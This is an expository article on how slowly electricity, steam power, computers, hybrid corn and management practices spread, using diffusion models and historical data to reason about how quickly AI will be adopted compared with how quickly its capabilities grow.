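# Adoption lags of general-purpose technologies and what they mean for AI timelines

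## The question and the terms it needs

An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its use by a specified group of people, firms or countries. Such lags have usually been long. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) fitted a model to the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later extension of that work published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies and 139 countries and puts the average at 41 years. Electricity and computers, which economists most often compare with artificial intelligence (AI), took decades to change whole economies.

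AI's abilities have been changing on a much shorter timescale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the pace in early 2026 at about tenfold a year but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

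A seven-month doubling in what a system can do under test is compatible with a 45-year lag in when countries took up a technology. The dispute is over how much the test results should change expectations about adoption. Many forecasters expect AI to transform the world within years. If they are right, either AI will avoid the usual lag or the lag will matter less than it did before.

The 45-year figure is also only a rough guide. Comin and Hobijn found that lags varied widely between technologies and between countries, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The figure's implications for AI also depend on the starting date. If the 45 years began with the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, they ended in 2001. Only four years have passed since late 2022, when the chatbot ChatGPT brought language models to the general public.

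### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the usual test in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it in their comparison of electricity with information technology. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy. It keeps improving, so that its users' costs keep falling. And it makes further inventions easier in the sectors that use it, as the electric motor did for household appliances and machine tools. (Economists shorten the phrase to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in the names of OpenAI's models.)

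AI looks like a good candidate by this test. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that it appears to meet all three criteria: adoption is high and growing, companies are building coding assistants, search tools and new chips around it, and the core models are improving rapidly. They think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely, but leave their size and timing open.

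Wide use is one of the criteria for a general-purpose technology, so calling AI one in 2026 is partly a forecast that its use will keep spreading. The same Federal Reserve paper reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The historical list also includes only technologies that succeeded, so studies of adoption lags based on it leave out machines that factories tried and dropped. The definition does give a reason to expect delay, because a technology whose value comes largely from the inventions it prompts cannot deliver most of that value until people have made them.

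### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

People often use the "arrival" of a technology to mean different things. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the social process by which the level of adoption rises.

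In law, for example, the invention is a language model that researchers develop to read and write legal prose. The innovation is the product a software company makes by connecting the model to a database of case law, adding a check that the cited cases exist, and writing terms that protect clients' confidential information. Adoption happens when a firm of forty lawyers buys the product and a few of them start using it for first drafts. Diffusion is the product's spread to thousands of other firms, and it may bring changes that no single firm controls, such as how lawyers bill for work that used to take an hour and now takes five minutes, what junior staff do, and which filings a court will accept.

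Success at the first step can be a poor guide to progress at the last. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the exam emphasizes subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and gives little weight to practical skills that are hard to test. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to score because a filing has no single right answer.

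Software removes one old source of delay. A company can release a legal tool to every firm in a country at once, whereas an electric utility had to string wires. But after the release, lawyers still have to change their habits, learn where the tool fails and decide what to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that work to determine the pace of adoption.

### The logistic curve

Diffusion often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the last holdouts come in. The standard formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

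A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption settles. It can be well below 100%, since some law firms may never have a use for the tool. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half of K. The speed of adoption is set by r, which is a rate per year if t counts years, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

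Adoption rises at the rate rA(1 − A/K). The factor rA grows with the number of existing users, from whom others can learn. The factor 1 − A/K is the fraction of the ceiling K still unfilled, and it falls to zero as adoption approaches that ceiling.

The time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is a common measure of how long diffusion takes, and it depends only on r. When A(t) is 10% of K, the denominator equals 10, so exp(−r(t − t0)) equals 9. This happens (ln 9)/r years before the midpoint, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 90% of K, the exponential equals 1/9, which happens (ln 9)/r years after the midpoint. The climb therefore takes 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.39/r. With r = 0.22 a year, that is 20 years. Doubling r shortens the climb to ten years, and an r of about 0.88 shortens it to five.

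The twenty years leave out the earlier rise from 1% to 10%, which takes another 11 years on the same curve. Most people would hardly notice the technology during that time. Two writers can therefore quote very different adoption lags from the same curve if one starts counting at the first sale and the other at the first sign of popularity.

The formula describes a pattern but doesn't explain why r is 0.22 in one industry and 0.88 in another. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data, because the early part of a logistic curve looks like exponential growth and tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its measurements of AI ability. Anyone who fits one to the first few years of AI adoption has the same problem.

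### Breadth and intensity of use

"Share of users" also measures only breadth, which is how many people or firms use a technology at all. It leaves out intensity, which is how much of their work the technology does. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same toward breadth as one who drafts every contract with it, though the second uses it far more intensively.

The two measures can give opposite impressions of adoption at the same point in time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. Because most of them used it infrequently, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. According to the survey paper, generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the computer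 reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison leaves out hours of use, and that computers were expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. The objection is fair. A count of users cannot settle which technology spread faster, though this does not mean that AI has spread more slowly.

Economic historians have found the same split between countries. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that over two centuries poor countries closed much of their lag in first adopting new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. The World Intellectual Property Organization later estimated that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

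In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that, when measured by intensity of use, technologies did not spread along a logistic curve. One likely reason is that breadth has a natural ceiling and intensity often has none. A household can connect to the electricity grid only once, but it can go on buying appliances for decades. The logistic curve is therefore a reasonable first sketch of how many firms will use AI, but a much worse guide to how much work AI will do, which is what output mostly depends on.

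### Capability timelines and impact timelines

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do something, whether or not anyone uses it for that. An impact timeline is a forecast of when AI will have changed output, jobs, science or the distribution of power. Forecasters commonly use milestones of both kinds. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a capability milestone. "Transformative AI" usually means AI whose effects are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Some definitions require that these effects have already happened, while others require only that the AI could cause them, so a date for transformative AI means little unless the forecaster specifies which definition it uses.

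Suppose two lawyers agree that by 2030 a model will be able to do most of a junior associate's work, and that 1% of firms will hand the work over that year. They also agree on the ceiling. One thinks firms will copy each other quickly, with r = 1, so the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling in late 2034. The other expects insurers, courts and senior partners to slow adoption, with r = 0.15, so the curve reaches that point in about 2060. Their impact timelines differ by about 26 years even though they share a capability timeline.

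Actual disagreements are less clear-cut. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The latter three had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. Both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for three leading model families of 2025. They also agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* camp gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI and expected it to transform the world radically. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that humans would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least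 the next 50 years.

That last expectation concerns ability as much as uptake. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high benchmark scores show an AI can do the job, and METR itself cautions that its tasks come mostly from software, are cleaner than ordinary work, and suit a newcomer with no knowledge of the project. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that nobody will build strong AGI solely in a laboratory, because building it will take repeated contact with the real world. If so, slow adoption would also slow capability, and the two timelines would not be fully separable. *AI 2027* argues instead that AI can carry out most of the improvement itself once it automates AI research.

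One of the essay's shared forecasts already looks too cautious. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues cited the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems, as an example of AI speeding up research. The same paper found only small effects on aggregate productivity.

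Forecasters have drawn four main conclusions from this. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's effects will take decades, because there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can change. Others argue that sufficiently capable AI would spread quickly, since it could do much of the work of fitting itself into a business. *AI 2027* and others argue that a few early adopters are enough, especially AI companies that use their own models to build better ones. The fourth position is that capability and diffusion need separate forecasts. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives one set of odds for AGI and another for the "diffusion gap", the time from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them.

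## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread

People arguing about how fast AI will spread often compare it to the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David made this the standard comparison in 1990 with a short paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Thomas Edison began selling electricity from his Pearl Street station in Manhattan in 1882, and by about 1883 manufacturers were using it to drive machines. But at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. As History News Network summarizes David's argument, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. That evidence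 appeared about twenty years later.

### Electricity in American factories

In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, the energy researcher Warren Devine reported what powered American factory machines decade by decade, along with two measures of productivity.

| Year | Electric motors' share of machine-driving power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
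|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 5% to 78% in thirty years implies a growth rate (r) of about 0.14 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take about 31 years. Factories kept adding steam power at first. Between 1899 and 1909, they added 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machines directly, nearly as much as the 4.1 million horsepower they added in electric motors.

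Productivity gains took longer still. Output per hour rose only 12% between 1909 and 1919, while the motors' share of power doubled. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose 72%. Output per unit of capital had fallen by half over four decades, but by 1929 it had regained half of that loss.

### One large motor or many small ones

A typical factory of 1880 ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned a metal shaft, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the consequences. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The whole network turned all day even when few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a floor or the entire plant. Turning the shafts alone took between a third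 and three-quarters of the power.

The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing pulleys and shafts. Small workshops benefited because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal as a large one for the same work. Printers and clothing makers also valued the motor's cleanliness and steady speed. Big plants gained less because they already had efficient engines, and a motor that turned the same shafts lost the same power to friction.

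During the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, so they could shut down a department that had no work. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%. Manufacturers who judged electricity by the power bill therefore had little reason to adopt it quickly.

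The large gain came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while machines sharing a motor rarely all needed full power at once. But managers could now put machines anywhere, so they could arrange them in the order of the work and reduce the carrying of material between them. Without overhead shafts, cranes could travel to any part of the plant and roofs could be lighter.

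F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. That is many times the possible saving on fuel. Crocker was summarizing what manufacturers said about their own plants, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to report them, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

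### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

By 1904 most observers expected that individual motors would eventually drive nearly all large tools. Yet engineers were still defending group drive, in which one motor powered several machines, in 1926. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that the factory had kept its line shafts until 1962.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay in factory electrification largely to the old factories. Owners could not profitably scrap serviceable multistory buildings full of drive shafts just because a better layout existed. Power from regional utilities also became substantially cheaper in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917, and until then many manufacturers generated their own. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants, often on a single floor, around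 unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the combined input of labor and capital, grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. It had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before that. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if most industries shared the cause.

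The surge also had causes other than electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Expensive labor gave employers a strong reason to reorganize. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading during the same years. David and Wright therefore attribute the surge to separate developments that came together. The forty years after Pearl Street are a poor measure of how long electricity needed by itself, since the surge might have come sooner if power had become cheap or wages had risen earlier, and it might have come later without those changes.

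### Steam and computers

Steam took longer to spread, as Jason Crawford describes in a 2024 essay for Roots of Progress. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives arrived about a century after Newcomen's engine. In 1869, according to Devine, steam still provided only 52% of the power in American factories, and water provided the rest. Farmers were still plowing with horses two hundred years after the first engine. Railroads even increased the demand for horses for a time, because horses carried goods from the stations.

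Much of that wait was for better engines. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills, and some early factories used one to pump water upstream to turn a water wheel. James Watt's later engine turned smoothly but was too heavy to pull itself along a track. Steam's slow spread therefore reflects both slow improvement in the engines and slow adoption of them. Electricity is a clearer example of slow adoption, since a few manufacturers were already running machines on individual motors before 1900.

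In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox, and David wrote his 1990 paper in response to it. If computers were like the dynamo, the statistics were accurate but collected before the gains arrived. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) dates the microprocessor to 1971 and the first mass-market personal computers to 1977. The share of employed Americans who used a computer at work rose from a quarter in 1984 to 56% in 2003.

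American productivity growth revived after 1995, about 24 years after the first microprocessor. In 1999 David and Wright already saw signs of a faster phase ahead. The revival supports David's analogy, but it faded after about a decade, while the high growth that David and Wright say began in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s. Some economists think firms' unmeasured spending on software and reorganization hid part of the earlier gains, an idea known as the productivity J-curve.

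High expectations may also partly explain Solow's paradox. *Computers, Growth, and Google* cites a calculation by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that, over about 25 years, information technology contributed more to American growth than steam had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity.

### Measuring the lag across countries

Case studies like these are easy to cherry-pick, so the cross-country estimates are a useful check. Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, the telegraph, electricity, cars, aircraft, personal computers and the internet, using data from 1820 to 2003. Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of the technology's later growth.

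In Comin and Hobijn's model, the logarithm of a technology's use in a country depends on the country's income, a steady trend, a constant, and a term proportional to ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), which is 0.2 five years after adoption and 0.02 after fifty years. Growth that is still slowing sharply therefore implies recent adoption, and a nearly straight line implies adoption long ago, whatever the level of use. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to a 1788 patent, the method gives adoption years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

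In a 2008 draft, the method produced 1,278 estimates, but almost a third were implausible, meaning that they put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn kept the 836 that were both plausible and precise. The average lag in the draft was 47 years, compared with 45 in their published version. The draft's median was lower, at 35 years, because some very long lags raised the average.

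Countries took about 4.3 years less to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. Comin and Hobijn point out that this trend cannot continue forever. Electricity and ChatGPT are 140 years apart, so the trend would shorten the lag by 60 years, which is more than the whole lag for electricity. The later World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, puts the average lag at 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

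Early arrival did not guarantee heavy use. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates the difference with telephone calls in six countries, whose growth curves have roughly the same shape but are shifted horizontally and vertically. The horizontal shift is the lag, and the vertical shift is the difference in intensity, which Comin and Mestieri found widening. According to *technologies and their diffusion* (2018), a blog post that quotes their paper, they concluded that diffusion accounts for most of the divergence in productivity between countries, and that intensity matters more to this divergence than the lag.

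The internet reached countries after an average of six years, but the WIPO estimates imply that developing economies typically use it at about 44% of the intensity of advanced ones. The same paper finds that the intensity gap is closing for technologies invented since 1990. However, the only technologies in that group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. The evidence that digital technology has ended the old pattern is therefore thin.

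### Longer transitions and national advantage

In a much larger-scale comparison, also published by Roots of Progress, Crawford guesses that the transition to an "intelligence age" will take decades, because agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. Crawford does not rule out sustained economic growth of more than 10% a year once the transition happens.

Crawford agrees that each transition was faster than the last, and the guess already reflects this by going from thousands of years to hundreds and then to tens. The next transition might take only years, though two past transitions provide only one ratio to extend. If agriculture took 3,000 years to spread and industry took 300, the next transition would take 30 years, but if they took 5,000 and 200, it would take eight. The historical dates are too vague to choose between these estimates.

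Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, focuses more on which countries gained from these technologies. In the ChinaTalk interview *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argued that countries gained a lasting advantage more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it first. Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution rested on many ordinary mechanics and machinists who could put iron machinery to work across industries. The United States overtook Britain with interchangeable parts and a broad base of mechanical engineers, even though other countries had better research centers.

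Ding's later examples are countries that failed to spread computers widely through their economies. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy never computerized at scale. Japan won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and semiconductor components in the 1980s. Its productivity reached about 90% of the American level and then stalled. Ding attributes this partly to Japan training too few software engineers to spread computers through the rest of the economy.

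Comparing a handful of great powers cannot separate the effects of diffusion from those of everything else that changed, and Ding grants that fiscal and monetary policy also mattered in Japan. Comin and Hobijn's larger sample gives the argument some support, as they estimate that differences in adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the income gaps between countries. They also attribute 54% of the variation in lags to the technology and only 18% to the country, so institutions can shorten a lag, but the nature of the technology usually matters more.

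### What a forecaster can infer

A forecaster who wants a base rate from this history has to choose when to start and stop counting. For electricity, the possible start dates span at least 30 years. *Computers, Growth, and Google* dates Werner von Siemens's dynamo to 1866. Edison's first sales came in 1882. Esposito and Zhang treat the Niagara power line of 1896 as the first usable product.

| Start of the count | Years to 5% of factory power (1899) | Years to 50% (about 1918) | Years to 78% (1929) |
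|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens's dynamo, 1866 | 33 | 52 | 63 |
| Edison's first sales, 1882 | 17 | 36 | 47 |
| Niagara power line, 1896 | 3 | 22 | 33 |

All nine numbers describe the same technology in the same country. Applying them to AI also requires choosing which AI milestone corresponds to which milestone in electrification. Esposito and Zhang date AI's breakthrough to 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared, and its first usable product to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. AI would reach the equivalent of electricity supplying half of factory power in 2048 if 2012 corresponds to 1882, or in 2041 if 2019 corresponds to 1896. Matching ChatGPT's release in 2022 to Edison's first sales in 1882 moves the date to 2058.

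The choice of start date also distorts the lags in larger datasets. The WIPO paper gives electric cars a lag of 37 years because it counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Electric cars were on American roads around 1900, and counting from then would roughly triple the lag.

The choice of technologies matters at least as much. Extending the WIPO paper's trend for all 31 technologies to a technology invented in 2022 gives a typical lag of about eight years. Its trend for technologies since 1990 gives less than two years, but that trend is based only on three generations of mobile network. Both figures measure the time until countries start using a technology, which can be long before it changes their economies.

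Adding more general-purpose technologies to the list would not necessarily help. Some economists include lasers, the factory system and mass production, but David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. Many of the entries are also not independent trials. For example, mass production spread alongside electric motors, and computers need electricity.

Among steam, electricity and computers, the shortest wait between the first usable product and a clear rise in national productivity was about 18 years, from the personal computers of 1977 to the productivity revival of 1995. If AI's wait comes from the same distribution as these three, it has a one in four chance of being the shortest of the four. The long trend toward shorter lags is a reason to put that chance higher. Three cases are too few to establish how much shorter AI's wait might be, which depends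 on why the earlier delays happened and how many of their causes apply to AI.

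## Why good ideas spread slowly among people

Old buildings and expensive power explain much of the delay in electrifying factories, but ideas that require neither new buildings nor cheap power have also spread slowly. Surgeons took decades to adopt clean operating methods, and textile mills have gone without simple management routines that would have made them more productive. Most of the delay in such cases comes from people. They have to find out whether an idea works for them, someone has to pay for the trial, and those who know the answer have to persuade everyone else.

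### Finding out whether it works

The classic study of this process is Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of corn, and it yields more than the open-pollinated seed that farmers planted before. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed across American states and smaller farming districts, and asked what determined each curve's starting date, speed and ceiling.

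Districts started using hybrid corn more than a decade apart. The breeding method goes back at least to 1918, and large-scale commercial use began in the early 1930s. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, counted a district as having started once hybrids covered 10% of its corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not until after 1948. Southern farmers could hardly have started much earlier, because good southern hybrids began to appear only in the mid-1940s. A hybrid bred for one length of growing season often does badly in another, so breeders had to develop new strains for each locality. Seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed.

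Profit also affected how quickly farmers switched once they could buy the seed. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than the old seed almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels depended on how productive the land already was. A 15% improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farmers in and around Iowa switched fastest, and those in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta switched slowest. The share of corn acreage eventually planted with hybrids was also higher where they were more profitable. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where many farmers would have lost money on them.

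Even in Iowa, where nearly everyone stood to gain, farmers took several years to switch to the new seed. They doubted it, and almost none planted their whole acreage with it the first time. Griliches compares their behavior to a statistical test in which an experimenter keeps sampling until the difference between two groups is clear. In the simplest version, the number of trials needed is proportional to s²/d², where d is the true gain and s is the typical random variation in yields. If their yields vary equally, a farmer who stands to gain 3 bushels needs about six times as many trials as one who stands to gain 7.5. Corn gives only one harvest a year, so the extra trials can take a long time.

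Farmers can also learn from a neighbor's harvest, which gives them a reason to wait. Suppose two neighbors each think a new seed is equally likely to earn them an extra $40 a year or lose them $60. Planting it for one year costs an expected $10. The planter then knows whether to continue, which is worth an expected $20 in every later year. But if one neighbor plants it, the other gets the same knowledge for free. Each would rather go second, and every year that both wait costs each of them an expected $20.

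Trying an idea on a small scale reduces this problem because it lets the first adopters risk less. Public testing also helps. Agricultural experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began hybrid research early, and Griliches cites their work as one reason hybrid corn spread north faster than south.

Rural sociologists had emphasized farmers' education, personality and social status rather than profit. Griliches could not explain differences between states with measures of living standards, but he accepted that personal traits could determine which farmers within a state adopted first. Poor farmers also tended to have poor corn land, so the data could not easily separate the two explanations. The best evidence that profit mattered comes from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were slow to adopt hybrids although they were not especially poor.

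Large companies can be slow too. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* cites Edwin Mansfield's 1961 finding that half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt two important technologies, by-product coke ovens and continuous annealing lines. All the major firms eventually adopted both.

### Paying for the experiment

Trying a new seed on a few acres is cheap, but turning an invention into a product can cost millions of dollars before anyone knows whether it will sell. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives the example of a project that costs $110 to commercialize and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It returns $100 on average, so an investor who has to pay the full $110 upfront will turn it down.

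Now suppose a preliminary test has a 10% chance of going well, and that a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. The overall chance is still 1%, but the investor pays the $110 only after a good result, when the project has an expected profit of $890. A 10% chance of $890 is worth $89, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that.

Venture capital firms use the same logic when they fund startups in stages and stop after bad results. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of American startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total gross return. Investors had trouble recognizing the winners in advance. At one successful firm, the correlation between the partners' first scores and the eventual returns was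 only 0.1. That figure covers only the startups the firm chose to fund, so the partners may have been better at rejecting bad ideas than at ranking promising ones.

The $89 limit also depends on the investor keeping all the value of a success. In practice, rivals can see from a successful product that the idea works and copy it without paying for the failures. If the investor keeps a share s of the $10,000, the most the test is worth to them is 0.1 × (0.1 × $10,000s − $110), or $100s − $11. Keeping half the value reduces that limit from $89 to $39. An investor who expects to keep less than 11% will not pay for the test, although it is still worth $89 to society.

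Patents help investors keep more of the value, as do buyers for partial results. Biotechnology and clean energy both need large investments and long waits, yet biotechnology attracts much more venture capital. Kerr and colleagues attribute this partly to the pharmaceutical companies that buy promising drugs. A startup that raises a drug's estimated chance of success from 0.1% to 5% can sell it at that point, because buyers can check the science and a patent protects it. Clean-energy startups have fewer such buyers, and some have to build a large plant to learn whether their process is economical.

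Funding in stages also creates the risk that investors may lose interest in a whole field before the next stage. If a sound project needs three more rounds of funding and each has a 20% chance of falling through for reasons unrelated to its merits, it has only a 51% chance of getting all three. Kerr and colleagues find that startups first funded during investment booms fail more often than others but are worth more when they succeed. The most experimental ideas may therefore go unfunded until a boom.

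Large companies can pay for their own trials, but their managers often struggle to end a failing project, partly because they worry about their careers. A company that cannot stop bad projects has good reason to start only safe ones. Cheaper trials reduce the problem. By one industry estimate, cloud computing and free software cut the cost of setting up some internet companies from $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade, and investors began to back more young, inexperienced founders.

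### How imitation spreads an idea

A successful trial changes little until other people hear about it and copy it. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published an influential model of this process:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. Outside influence, such as advertising or news, gives each person who has not yet adopted a chance of about p of adopting in a given year. Imitation adds qF to that chance, so its effect starts at zero and grows as more people adopt.

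If 1,000 firms have p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, about 10 adopt in the first year. In the second year, each remaining firm has a 1.4% chance of adopting (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01), so about 14 more do. About 19 adopt in the third year, which brings the total to only 43. This rough arithmetic leaves out imitation within each year, so the table uses the equation's exact solution.

| Outside influence (p) | Imitation (q) | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
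|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10.5 | 69 | 230 |

Without imitation, it would take 69 years, instead of nine, for half the firms to adopt. Doubling outside influence mostly makes adoption start earlier, while doubling imitation also makes it much faster later on. With no outside influence (p = 0), the equation becomes a logistic curve with r = q, but adoption can't start unless some firms have already adopted.

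Adoption can follow an S-shape even if every firm decides alone, for example when a machine gets steadily cheaper and firms differ in how much they would gain from it. A good fit to the Bass curve therefore does not prove that people are copying one another. The Bass model also treats the number of eventual adopters as fixed. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) instead lets the ceiling for each technology rise as related technologies grow, which suits a general-purpose technology better. In its simulations, growth can restart after a plateau, but too much investment can produce chaotic booms and busts. This newer model is theoretical, and the paper compares it only with broad trends.

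### The mills that left money on the table

Imitation can be very weak even when the gains are large. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with control plants. The consultants introduced routines such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received consulting had opened more plants. Only 17 firms took part, so the exact size of the productivity gain is uncertain, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the consultants simply worked with better firms.

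These routines needed little new equipment, yet the mills had not adopted them. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the main reason was a lack of information. Owners had not heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable. Badly run mills stayed open because well-run firms could expand only as far as their directors had time to manage, which was not enough to drive competitors out of business.

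*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on the mills nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received consulting were still better managed than the control plants, but they had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Many practices had spread between plants within a firm, but few had spread between firms. Lack of information cannot easily explain why a plant dropped a practice it had already used. Firms often said that managers had left or that directors had too little time.

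Employees can also have reasons to keep a good idea from spreading. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes an experiment in which economists gave soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new way of cutting material that reduced waste. Few firms were using it 15 months later. Firms paid their cutters by the piece, so owners kept the savings, while cutters risked earning less because the unfamiliar method slowed them down. Some employees misled owners about the method's value. The economists then offered one cutter and one printer at each firm about a month's wages for showing the owner that they could use the method, and adoption rose significantly.

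### Delays in medicine and science

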